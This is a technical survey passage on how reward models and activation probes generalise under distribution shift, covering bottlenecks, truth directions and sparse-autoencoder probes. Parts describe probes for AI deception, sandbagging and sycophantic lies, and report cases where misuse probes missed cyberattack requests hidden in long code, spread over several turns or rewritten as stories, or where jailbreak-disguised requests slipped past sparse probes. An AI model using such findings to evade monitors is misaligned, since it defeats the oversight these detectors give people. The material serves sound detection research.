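Many adaptation methods deliberately look for features that are distributed in the same way in both domains. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which such features match the domains perfectly and ruin the classifier. Each example is a single number $x$:

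| | Range of $x$ | Positive label when | After the shift | Positive label when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −1 to 0 | $x > -1/2$ | 0 to 1 | $z > 1/2$ |
| Target | 1 to 2 | $x < 3/2$ | 0 to 1 | $z < 1/2$ |

Before the shift, one rule is right about every example in both domains: call $x$ positive if it lies between −1/2 and 3/2. The new representation $z$ adds 1 to every source number and subtracts 1 from every target number. Both domains are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so nothing in $z$ distinguishes them, and the divergence is zero. But the labels have become opposites. Whatever a classifier decides about a given $z$, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so

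$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T = 1$$

for every possible classifier. The best joint error has gone from 0 to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong about the entire target.

Something similar could happen with response length. Suppose the labelled responses are short and the longer ones are better, while the trained policy writes long responses and the shorter ones are better. A scorer that sees the actual length can learn to prefer a moderate length. Subtracting each set's average length removes the difference between the sets, but also the information the scorer needs to tell moderate length from excessive length.

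Zhao and colleagues also prove a general limit for cases where the share of positive examples changes:

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_{\text{labels}} - d_{\text{features}}\big)^2.$$

The two distances (the square roots of Jensen-Shannon divergences) run from 0 to 1 and measure how much the labels and the features differ between domains. The inequality applies when the labels differ at least as much as the features. If a probe detects acceptable answers, and 50% of the labelled answers but 90% of the policy's are acceptable, perfectly matched features imply a total error of at least 0.07. A direct calculation gives a much higher minimum of 0.4, because with matched features the probe accepts the same share of both sets, so its two error rates must add up to at least the 40-point difference. Improving the policy would therefore make matched features worse for this kind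 of probe. The limit doesn't constrain reward models that compare pairs in random order, since the first response is better half the time in any domain.

Zhao and colleagues used three collections of handwritten and photographed digits to train networks to classify source digits using features that don't reveal which collection an image came from. Accuracy on the target collection rose within ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training images kept improving. The collections contained the ten digits in different proportions, as in the theorem.

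### When compression alone is enough

Most bottlenecks proposed for scorers choose features using the labelled set and a preference for compact representations, without using on-policy text. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, worked out conditions under which compression is enough and others under which it fails.

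Methods for learning invariant features are designed for training data that come from several *environments*, which are datasets collected under different conditions. An *invariant* feature has the same relationship to the label in every environment, while a spurious feature's relationship to it varies. One way to find invariant features is to require a representation for which the same final classifier is optimal in every training environment. Adding an information bottleneck favors, among accurate classifiers, the one whose output has the least entropy, meaning that it carries the least information.

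Compression alone can work when the invariant features contain all the information the input has about the label. Suppose the label copies one bit, the signal, and a second, spurious bit agrees with the signal 90% of the time. Many classifiers that put some weight on both bits make no mistakes on the labelled data. But a representation with both bits has an entropy of 1.47 bits, while the signal alone has an entropy of 1 bit and predicts the label just as well, so a bottleneck drops the spurious bit.

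Ahuja and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. In their setting, ordinary training fails with or without the invariance requirement, and adding a bottleneck makes both succeed. The theorem sets no minimum number of environments, so a single labelled set could qualify. But it assumes that the invariant features separate the classes with a margin, that the spurious features are a noisy linear function of the invariant ones, and that the invariant features in new data stay within the range of the training data. They also prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success without the last assumption, because many boundaries fit the training data equally well but disagree outside it. A policy in training may well violate this assumption by writing text that is better or worse than anything in the labelled set.

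Compression fails when a spurious feature adds information about the label. In another example from the paper, the label depends on whether two signal bits differ, with random noise, and a spurious bit copies the noisy label with fewer errors. If the noise flips 20% of labels and the copy is wrong 10% of the time, the two signal bits predict the label with 80% accuracy, while the spurious bit reaches 90%. The spurious bit is more compact and more accurate, so a bottleneck keeps it and discards the signal.

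A guarantee for this situation exists in linear regression, but it requires invariance and more than $2d$ sufficiently varied environments, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. With 4,096 activations, that would mean more than 8,192 separately collected labelled sets. Fewer may be enough in practice, but one is not, because the best classifier for a single training environment is automatically the best in every training environment, so the invariance requirement excludes nothing.

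It isn't obvious whether invariant features are fully informative about preference labels. Ahuja and colleagues think these features are fully informative in most datasets with human labels, because people label a picture by its subject and not its background. They make an exception for blurred pictures, where the background may influence the annotator. Similarly, someone comparing two technical answers that they can't check may judge them by their length or how confident they sound.

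Their experiments, which penalised the variance of a network's representation as a stand-in for its entropy, mostly agree with the theory. The table gives accuracy on new environments:

| Task | Ordinary training | Bottleneck | Invariance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, colour adds nothing to the digit | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Coloured digits, colour adds information about the label | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
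| Wildlife photographs (Terra Incognita) | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| Objects in photographs (COCO) | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

The bottleneck improved accuracy on the two photographic tasks, where the labels presumably depend only on the subject. Where colour carried extra information, the bottleneck raised accuracy a lot, but only to the level of guessing between two classes.

### Letting target labels choose the features

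Labels from the target change the problem because they bear directly on the joint error. Ben-David and colleagues consider a classifier trained to minimise a mixture of target error, with weight $\alpha$, and source error, with weight $1-\alpha$. The mixture can differ from the true target error by at most

$$(1-\alpha)\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda\big).$$

Giving the target half the weight therefore halves the contribution of both the divergence and the joint error. But a small target set gives a noisy estimate, so restricting the classifier becomes useful again, this time to help it learn from few labels.

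In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) gave an influential demonstration of what target labels can do. They trained networks in the usual way on data with a known spurious feature, then replaced the last layer with one fitted on a smaller set in which that feature no longer predicted the label. In the Waterbirds task, for instance, a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the spurious feature is the background. The training data contained 3,498 and 1,057 images in the two groups whose backgrounds matched the bird, but only 184 and 56 in the two groups whose backgrounds did not. The smaller set had equal numbers from all four groups.

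The table gives accuracy on the worst-served group, with average accuracy in brackets:

| Task | Usual spurious cue | Original last layer | Retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 74.9% (98.1%) | 92.9% (94.2%) |
| CelebA, hair colour | gender | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
| MultiNLI, sentence pairs | negation words | 65.9% (82.8%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |
| CivilComments, toxicity | mentions of a social group | 55.6% (92.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

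Average accuracy fell in every task because the spurious cue helps on data like the original training set, so the original layer would have scored higher on held-out data of that kind.

The network had already learned the features it needed for the right answer. A network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds scored 38.4% on its worst group, but about 94% when the test images had plain grey backgrounds. The original last layer had put too much weight on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues used a penalty that pushes weights to exactly zero, which allowed the new last layer to drop features, but the balanced labels determined which features it dropped.

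To build the balanced set, someone must know the spurious feature and label it. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues removed this requirement in 2023 by retraining the last layer on held-out training examples, giving more weight to those the network got wrong. The method still needs some examples that break the spurious pattern. On-policy text might supply them if, for example, training has already produced long but bad answers and someone labels them.

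Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Project and Probe*, combined target labels with an explicit bottleneck. Their method first uses the source labels to find $k$ directions in a frozen network's activations. The first direction is the best single predictor of the labels, and each later one is the best predictor at right angles to those before it. The method then projects the activations onto these directions and trains a linear classifier on the resulting $k$ numbers, using a small labelled sample from the target. The classifier can therefore use only features selected with the source labels.

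With $M$ target labels, the classifier's error above the best achievable is, up to constants and a term that does not depend on $k$, at most

$$\|(I-\Pi_k)\,w_T\| + \sqrt{k/M}.$$

Here $w_T$ is the ideal linear classifier for the target and $\Pi_k$ projects onto the $k$ directions, so the first term is the length of the part of $w_T$ that the bottleneck discards. The second term accounts for the error from learning with few labels. Reducing the number of directions from 1,024 to 16 divides this second term by eight, but such a narrow bottleneck may discard much of $w_T$, particularly if the target is very different from the source.

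On six image datasets, the method did as well as or better than random projections and retraining on all features, and its advantage was largest when labels were scarce. With one labelled image per class, it reached 91.2% on Living17, a set of animal categories, compared with 87.1% for retraining on all features. With five images per class, the scores were 99.2% and 98.8%. These counts leave out the labels in a separate target validation set, which Chen and colleagues used to choose the number of directions and other settings.

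The best number of directions depended on the shift. If the spurious correlation still held in the target, a single direction was often best. When the target contained only groups where the correlation failed, the classifier needed more directions and more labels. In simulations, too narrow a projection lowered accuracy by up to 40 percentage points. In reinforcement learning, the policy usually moves further from the labelled set as training continues, so a scorer's bottleneck that is the right width at the start may be much too narrow later.

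### Two cases from 2026

One deployed example is the set of probes Google uses to detect misuse of its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short or spread over several turns of conversation, but some test prompts hid an attack request in up to about a million tokens of ordinary code.

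| Probe | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| New design, highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Both linear probes learn their weights by averaging over all tokens, but they combine the token scores on a new prompt differently. One averages the scores over the whole prompt, which is a severe restriction because it discards the information that a few tokens looked very suspicious. This did little harm on short prompts, so short prompts alone gave no reason to avoid it. The other takes the highest running average, which caught nearly all of the long attacks but also flagged many harmless prompts.

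The new design, which combines attention with short windows, largely solved the problem without any long training prompts. Adding long prompts to an ordinary attention probe's training data worked equally well but made training cost 22 times as much. The new design still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad reliability requires both a suitable architecture and varied training data. No probe was best on every kind of shift. They tested only user prompts, so the experiment did not train a policy to fool the probes.

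Huang and colleagues adapt a reward model to the policy during reinforcement learning by giving the reward model more information. Their method, R2M, adds a small attention module that takes as input the policy's last-layer activations alongside the reward model's. After each policy update, R2M retrains only this module and the final scoring head, which keeps the computation low. Accuracy on the test pairs of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, rose from 72.3% for the original reward model to 77.4% after training with one policy and 78.6% with another.

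The extra information from the policy's activations seems to matter. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, ordinary training gave a length-adjusted win rate of 28.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat responses. Updating the scoring head alone raised the win rate to 31.0%, and R2M raised it to 34.5%. When random noise replaced the policy's activations, the win rate was 25.4%.

R2M collects no new judgements. For each prompt, it takes the responses that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest, and trains the reward model to prefer the highest. If the reward model overrates long answers, long answers will tend to win, and the update will reinforce the mistake. The accuracy gain on UltraFeedback was measured on a fixed set of responses, so it does not establish that the reward model scores the trained policy's responses more accurately.

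To supply the missing judgements, a developer could sample responses from the current policy, have people or a trusted model compare them, and refit the scorer on the results. Huang and colleagues consider retraining a full reward model at every step too expensive, but refitting a last layer or a probe takes very little computation, and the image experiments suggest that a modest number of labels can help a lot. Preferences between two good answers are noisier than labels for pictures of birds, so the scorer would probably need more of them. The labels also go out of date as the policy changes, so the developer would have to keep collecting new ones.

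Refitting can only use features that still reach the last layer. In Kirichenko and colleagues' most extreme test, a simple spurious cue predicted every training label and the true feature was much harder to learn. Retraining the last layer could not fully recover the true feature. An early bottleneck, which discards features by design, can cause the same loss if it removes features that look useless on the labelled set but would matter for the policy's later text. A developer who expects to relabel therefore has a reason to keep the original activations and to choose any restriction again with each new batch of labels.

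## Linear probes and low-dimensional subspaces

If a model represented truth, honesty or correctness in the same few dimensions of its activations for every kind of text, a developer could find those dimensions once, ignore the rest, and have much less need for fresh labels for each new policy. Researchers have looked for such dimensions mostly with linear probes, and their results depend heavily on which texts they compare.

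### Finding a direction

The simplest probe is the *difference in means*, which subtracts the average activations of negative examples from those of positive ones:

$$w = \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}.$$

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) introduced the difference in means as "mass-mean probing" and found that it identified truth directions better than other linear methods. Logistic regression, the usual alternative, finds the weights that best predict the labels. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, those weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(\bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-})$, so a feature that varies little within each group gets a large weight. The difference in means does not adjust for variation within each group.

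In the earlier example with a crude fact check $a$ and polish $b$, the difference in means weights the two equally, while the best fit gives polish four times the weight. Switching from the best fit to the difference in means lowers $R^2$ from 0.83 to 0.76 and reduces the false gain when the policy adds polish from 2.0 to 1.1. But it raises the false gain when the policy exploits the fact check from 0.5 to 1.1. The difference in means relies less on whichever feature looked cleanest in the labelled set, which helps only if that feature is the one that fails.

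A principal-component probe restricts the activations before fitting. *HalluWord* (2026), a benchmark for detecting words that vision-language models have made up, includes a test of how many components to keep. A probe trained on one model reads five others through linear maps between their activations. The table gives F1, a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms:

| Components kept | Original model | Average of five other models |
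|---|---|---|
| 64 | 67.1 | 48.7 |
| 128 | 68.0 | 49.4 |
| 256 | 67.7 | 49.1 |
| 512 | 68.3 | 47.0 |

The widest probe was the best on the original model and the worst on the others, as the argument for bottlenecks predicts. But the differences are small and come from a single random seed. The shift is also from one model to another, so the widest probe may have done worse only because the less variable components are harder to map between models.

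### A two-dimensional truth subspace

A probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" can fail on sentences that contain the word "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why. They gave the model Llama 3 8B true and false statements on six topics, in affirmative and negated versions, and recorded 4,096 activations at the end of each statement. They then approximated the activations by

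$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average for the statement's topic and type, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements, while $t_P$ reverses when the statement is negated.

A probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot tell the two directions apart and learns their sum, $t_G + t_P$. On negated statements, true and false differ by $2(t_G - t_P)$, so the gap between them along the learned direction is

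$$2\big(\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2\big).$$

If the two directions are about equally long, the gap vanishes and the probe performs at chance. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe reverses the true and false labels on negated statements.

Two principal components explained more than 60% of the truth-related variation across affirmative and negated statements. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a third large component. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) used a different method and also found about two dimensions, with separate directions for "true" and "false" that are not exact opposites.

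Bürger and colleagues turned their subspace into a severe bottleneck. Their probe sees two numbers: the activation along $t_G$, rescaled for the length of the statement, and the activation along a direction that separates negated from affirmative sentences. They compared it with logistic regression on all the activations:

| Test | Two numbers | All activations |
|---|---|---|
| New topics | 93.9% | 94.5% |
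| Statements with "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% |
| The model's own lies and truthful replies | 95% | 79% |

The last row directly tests the probes on text written by the model whose activations they read. Llama 3 8B played characters such as an estate agent, with or without a reason to lie, in 52 scenarios. Bürger sorted its replies by hand and found 49 clear lies and 55 clear truths. The two-number probe also varied less between training samples, by 2 points compared with 8 for the full probe. The activations contained topic-specific features that predicted truth even without the two main directions, and the full probe could use them.

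*Truth is Universal* probably provides the best evidence that a subspace can help on a model's own text, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. The conference abstract gives 82% accuracy on real-world lies, 11 points above an earlier approach, while the slides give 93.8% for a linear classifier on the 52 scenarios. Bürger and colleagues also found the subspace by using what they knew about negation and collecting sentences that broke the misleading pattern. On new topics, the nearest thing here to an ordinary held-out test, the probe without a bottleneck was slightly more accurate.

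### Transfer between kinds of truth

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven datasets, including general knowledge, biology and mathematics. The probes transferred well among general-knowledge datasets but poorly to biology and mathematics. Training on six datasets did not remove the drop on the seventh, and neither did replacing the linear probe with a mixture of sixteen small neural networks.

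One of their tests is in effect a bottleneck experiment. They trained a probe on a seventh dataset's labels but restricted it to combinations of the probe directions from six other datasets. Even with those labels, it did worse than a probe that could use all the activations, so part of what predicted correctness on the seventh dataset lay outside the subspace spanned by the six directions.

Azizian and colleagues also found that most pairs of probe directions were far from parallel, with cosine similarities below 0.5 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports a similar result for correctness directions from science questions, school biology and common misconceptions, with no pair above 0.31 in any of five models.

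Angles can mislead, however, because activations vary strongly along some directions and hardly at all along others. In the 8,192 dimensions that Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, examined, the data had an effective dimension below 100. Two probes can therefore point in very different directions and still rank texts almost identically. Ying and colleagues weighted the comparison by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

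$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

The correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, while the ordinary cosine between the probes' directions explained 56%. The failed transfers that Azizian and colleagues measured are therefore stronger evidence than the angles between the directions.

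Ying and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. But those probes scored only about 0.55 AUROC on two other kinds of lie. In one, the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the prompt asks for dishonest statements, so a true statement goes against what the user expects.

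A probe trained on all the domains together worked on all of them. Its first direction reached accuracies from 85% on logical claims to 100% on insider trading, and further directions orthogonal to it also worked across domains. After removing the shared directions, Ying and colleagues still found others that worked in one domain but were near chance elsewhere. So a few dimensions are widely shared, but a probe trained on one dataset can learn a mixture of shared and domain-specific directions. Even a direction that fits every dataset collected so far may miss a new kind of lie, as happened when Azizian and colleagues held out one task.

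Training a model can also change how much its representations of different kinds of truth have in common. Probes trained on four of the five kinds detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the corresponding chat models. Each model had its own probe, so fixing this drop would require labels for sycophantic lies, not just realigning old probe weights to new activations. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) report that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, and that even a simple instruction to judge correctness changes them.

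### Transfer between kinds of deception

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for linear deception probes on Llama 3.3 70B. It released the dialogues from three settings: playing a dishonest character, concealing insider trading, and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). A follow-up gave the same dialogues to five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and trained a separate probe for each model and dataset.

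On held-out examples from the same dataset, the models' average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across the 30 tests that used a probe trained on a different dataset, the average was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing, and 11 of the 30 values were below 0.5. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging showed the clearest reversal, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273, which means they usually ranked deceptive responses below honest ones.

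Reversing such a probe's sign would make it fairly good at detecting sandbagging, but a developer would need labels from the new dataset to know the sign was wrong. The role-play data are free dialogue and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers, so the difference in format may explain much of the failure. Even the smallest model's probe separated honest from deceptive sandbagging almost perfectly, which suggests a shortcut more than a deep representation of deception. The dialogues all came from the 70B model, so the smaller models were processing another model's text. The result doesn't show that the original 70B probe fails in the same way.

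*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tests whether a bottleneck can fix this kind of failure. It uses Llama 3.1 8B, one of the five models in the follow-up, and trains probes on the role-play data after projecting the activations onto chosen principal components. Probes using a small set of components transferred to insider trading and sandbagging, but ranking the components with either the training data or the new data failed to find that set. A language model judging the components recovered part of the set without data from the new settings.

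The useful subspace existed, but the obvious statistics did not identify it, which casts some doubt on the claim that a bottleneck can be chosen from the labelled set alone. The judge's partial success suggests that knowing what a component represents can help more than knowing how well it predicts the existing labels.

### From other models' text to the model's own

Changing the dataset usually also changes the subject, the format and the kind of deception. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of who wrote the text. Its dataset, DolusChat, contains 65,000 prompts with facts that an assistant might conceal, each with a truthful and a deceptive response written by people or by leading commercial models. For comparison, the model under study wrote its own truthful and deceptive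 responses to the same prompts. An AI judge checked these responses and found a valid pair for about 90% of the prompts.

The probe was a logistic regression on the activations of a middle layer. When both training and test responses came from the original dataset, its AUROC was above 0.98 for every model. For models larger than 1 billion parameters, the probe wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of truthful responses at a threshold that caught 90% of lies.

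Probes trained on the original responses did much worse on the model's own responses. At thresholds that caught nearly all lies, the probe on the 8-billion-parameter model flagged more than half of the truthful responses. On the 70-billion-parameter model, training the probe on the model's own responses kept false alarms about as low as in the original setting, up to the threshold that caught 90% of lies. But at that size, a probe trained on the model's own responses also raised many false alarms on the original ones. The model's own text is therefore a better match for the text that a scorer has to judge, though not a better training set in general.

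The original responses were terse and the models' own were not, so part of the failure probably comes from style. A subspace that excluded style might have helped, but Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test one. Their on-policy responses were only approximately on-policy, because they elicited the lies with special prompts and filtered the results with the judge. They recommend training the probe on the model's own text whenever the probe will be used on such text.

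False alarms can rise even when a probe still ranks texts well. Tsatsos found that a threshold chosen on one dataset did not transfer to another, and that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that only sounded harmful. If all scores rise by the same amount, a monitor with a fixed threshold fails, but reinforcement learning that compares responses to the same prompt is unaffected. The drop in AUROC that Hollinsworth and colleagues observed is more worrying for a probe used as a reward, because it means the ranking got worse.

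### Removing bias directions from a reward model

A developer who can't find a subspace for quality may still be able to remove the direction of a known fault. Fein and colleagues do this with the difference-in-means directions described earlier and call the method *mechanistic reward shaping*. They subtract the component along the fault's direction from the last layer's activations, just before the scalar head, and leave the reward model's weights unchanged. To remove several directions at once, they first make them perpendicular so that they don't subtract the same component twice.

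To test this on length, they measured how often five reward models preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one on school mathematics questions, with the correct answer in a concise or a verbose version:

| Reward model | Concise, before and after | Verbose, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5%, 45.8% | 83.7%, 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2%, 81.9% | 56.2%, 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9%, 84.5% | 71.0%, 81.4% |
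| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3%, 78.9% | 67.5%, 75.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2%, 75.3% | 67.7%, 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, had been picking verbose answers and could not recognise correct ones. Removing the length direction revealed this problem but did not fix it. The newer models could recognise correct answers, and for most of them removing the length direction recovered much of the accuracy they had lost on verbose answers.

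The penalty for expressed uncertainty was similarly easy to correct. Before the edit, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. The edit brought this drop close to zero in every model. Preferences for an answer's position in a list were harder to correct. On multiple-choice mathematics, the edit reduced the spread in DeBERTa's accuracy between positions from 27.7 points to 4.3, but it hardly changed Skywork-Llama-8B's.

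This method did not fix sycophancy. On one mathematics set, the edit increased how often wrong suggestions misled AllenAI-Llama-8B, from 75.6% to 88.7% of the questions it otherwise got right. Of the questions it otherwise got wrong, the share that correct suggestions fixed fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, the edit reduced how often wrong suggestions misled Skywork-Qwen-8B, from 36.5% to 16.0%, but the share of errors that correct suggestions fixed also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

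A separate test helps explain the difference. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell verbose from concise answers, removed the direction it used, and trained another. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so a single direction had carried nearly all the linear information about length. Agreement with right suggestions was hard to separate from agreement with wrong ones even before any direction was removed, with AUROCs from 0.49 to 0.77. A linear edit can't remove one and keep the other if the two are barely separable in the activations.

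Fein and colleagues also classed style as a bias that resists removal. All five reward models gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text typical of particular language models, which matters for a policy with its own style. The evidence that this bias resists removal is weaker, however, because in the same classifier test, removing one direction lowered AUROC to about 0.53 in four of the five models, much as it did for length.

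Removing a length direction does not make scores independent of length. On RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between length and reward in AllenAI-Llama-8B rose from 0.37 to 0.44 after the edit, presumably because the direction had been offsetting other features that correlate with length. This may be an improvement for a model that penalised long answers too heavily, but it shows why developers have to check the edited scores on the kind of text the model will judge.

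In best-of-64 selection on mathematics, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of the gain came from DeBERTa, and no other model changed by more than 0.2 points. On general chat prompts, selection improved for four reward models and worsened for AllenAI-Llama-8B. The candidates came from a fixed 1-billion-parameter model, so no policy could shift its bias to a feature the edit left in place.

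### Scores from hidden states and from token probabilities

A scalar head scores a response from its activations. Direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, instead gives the policy an *implicit reward*:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Implicit and explicit reward models can use the same language model, comparisons and loss. Yet *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* finds that implicit reward models tend to generalise worse, especially when the wording changes, because they rely more on superficial cues in individual tokens.

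One-word answers show how this happens. Suppose that training leaves the activations $h(x)$ on the prompt fixed and changes only the last layer, which holds a list of weights $U_v$ for each word $v$. The difference in log-probability between two answers is

$$\log \pi(v \mid x) - \log \pi(v' \mid x) = (U_v - U_{v'}) \cdot h(x).$$

If an annotator prefers "yes" to "no", training an implicit reward changes only the weights for those two words, so it still gives "certainly" and "never" the same score. A scalar head computes $u \cdot h(x,y)$ after the model has read the answer, and training moves $u$ towards the activations for "yes" and away from those for "no". If "certainly" produces activations similar to those for "yes", it gets a similar score.

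In practice, training changes the activations too, so the contrast is less extreme, but it still favours a scalar head for a policy whose wording drifts during training. The advantage comes from reading a representation in which different wordings of the same answer are close together, so it gives no reason to expect a narrower representation to do even better. If the activations group answers by length or tone, the head will also generalise by length or tone.

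### Fixed projections in reinforcement-learning agents

A theorem supports the fixed orthogonal projection for reinforcement-learning agents described earlier. An agent's *value function* estimates how much reward it can expect from a given situation or action. The theorem assumes that the best value function is linear in the encoder's features and that its dependence on them has rank $m$, so $m$ directions are enough to express it. If the projection keeps more than $m$ dimensions, the agent can still represent that function, and learning proceeds as it would in an equivalent low-dimensional model. In experiments, performance matched or exceeded the unrestricted agent's once the projection was wider than a small threshold, which depended far more on the complexity of the environment than on the width of the encoder.

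The theorem guarantees that a projection can preserve the right function, but a reward model must also avoid learning wrong ones. A linear reward has rank one, so even a very narrow projection can preserve it, but the same projection can also preserve a score that rewards length. The agents also keep receiving true rewards from the environment for their latest behaviour, which correct mistaken value estimates. A reward model fitted once to a labelled set gets no such correction as the policy's text changes.

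## Probes restricted to sparse autoencoder features

A projection keeps or discards whole directions, and one direction can mix many properties of a text. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these properties into different latents. If one latent tracked threats of violence and another tracked question marks, a probe could use the first and ignore the second. Several groups have tested such probes on unfamiliar text against *dense* probes, which can use every activation. The dense probes have usually done at least as well.

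### From activations to latents

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns the activations $h$ into latent strengths $z$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild $h$ from them:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + c), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_j z_j\, d_j.$$

Each latent $j$ has its own direction $d_j$ in the activations. The function $f$ sets most strengths to zero. In a JumpReLU autoencoder it keeps a latent's value only above a learned threshold, and in a TopK autoencoder it keeps a fixed number of the largest values. Training uses no labels. For a JumpReLU autoencoder it minimises

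$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_0,$$

where $\|z\|_0$ counts the active latents and $\lambda$ sets the price of each one.

Most of the experiments below use Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. One of these autoencoders has about 131,000 latents, of which an average of 114 are active on each token.

The reconstruction always leaves some error $\varepsilon = h - \hat h$. A dense linear score therefore splits into three parts:

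$$w \cdot h = w \cdot b + \sum_j (w \cdot d_j)\, z_j + w \cdot \varepsilon.$$

A linear probe on the reconstruction $\hat h$ can use every latent and loses only the last term. Comparing it with a dense probe on $h$ measures what the autoencoder loses, and comparing it with a k-sparse probe gives a rough estimate of the further loss from restricting the probe to a few latents.

### Fitting the probe

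Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, use the ranking by average difference described earlier and keep the $k$ latents with the largest values of

$$\big|\,\bar z_j^{+} - \bar z_j^{-}\,\big|.$$

They then fit a logistic regression on those $k$ numbers, with a penalty that can set some weights to zero. Because the ranking uses raw differences, a latent with large typical values has an advantage over an equally informative latent with small ones.

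Smith and colleagues tried both this ranking and an alternative, and got similar results. For the alternative, they fitted a penalised regression to all the latents, raised the penalty until only about $k$ had nonzero coefficients, and refitted the regression to those latents without the penalty.

An autoencoder produces a separate set of latents for every token, so a probe also needs a rule for combining them across tokens. Some probes use only the last token. Others use *max-pooling*, which takes each latent's highest value across the text. This choice matters a good deal in the results that favour sparse features.

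### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues wanted a probe that recognises requests for harmful help even when the user disguises them. They combined harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark with harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They added jailbreaks (text meant to get round a model's refusals) to harmful requests. They also wrapped some requests in instructions that made them harmless, such as asking how many words the request contained. This gave 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for ordinary testing.

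The shifted set had 3,850 examples from other sources, with different jailbreaks and innocuous wrappers, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals. When jailbreaks varied in strength, the weaker ones went into the training set to make the shift harder.

On Gemma 2 9B, a dense linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and ordinary test sets and about 0.999 on the shifted set. A probe on a single latent could not fit even the training data. With about 20 latents, the sparse probe was nearly perfect on the training and ordinary test sets but did distinctly worse on the shifted set. Fine-tuning the autoencoder on chat data closed about half the gap to the dense probe.

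Probes on the reconstruction help to locate the loss. The table shows how much performance they lost compared with a probe on the original activations:

| Autoencoder | Training set | Ordinary test set | Shifted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

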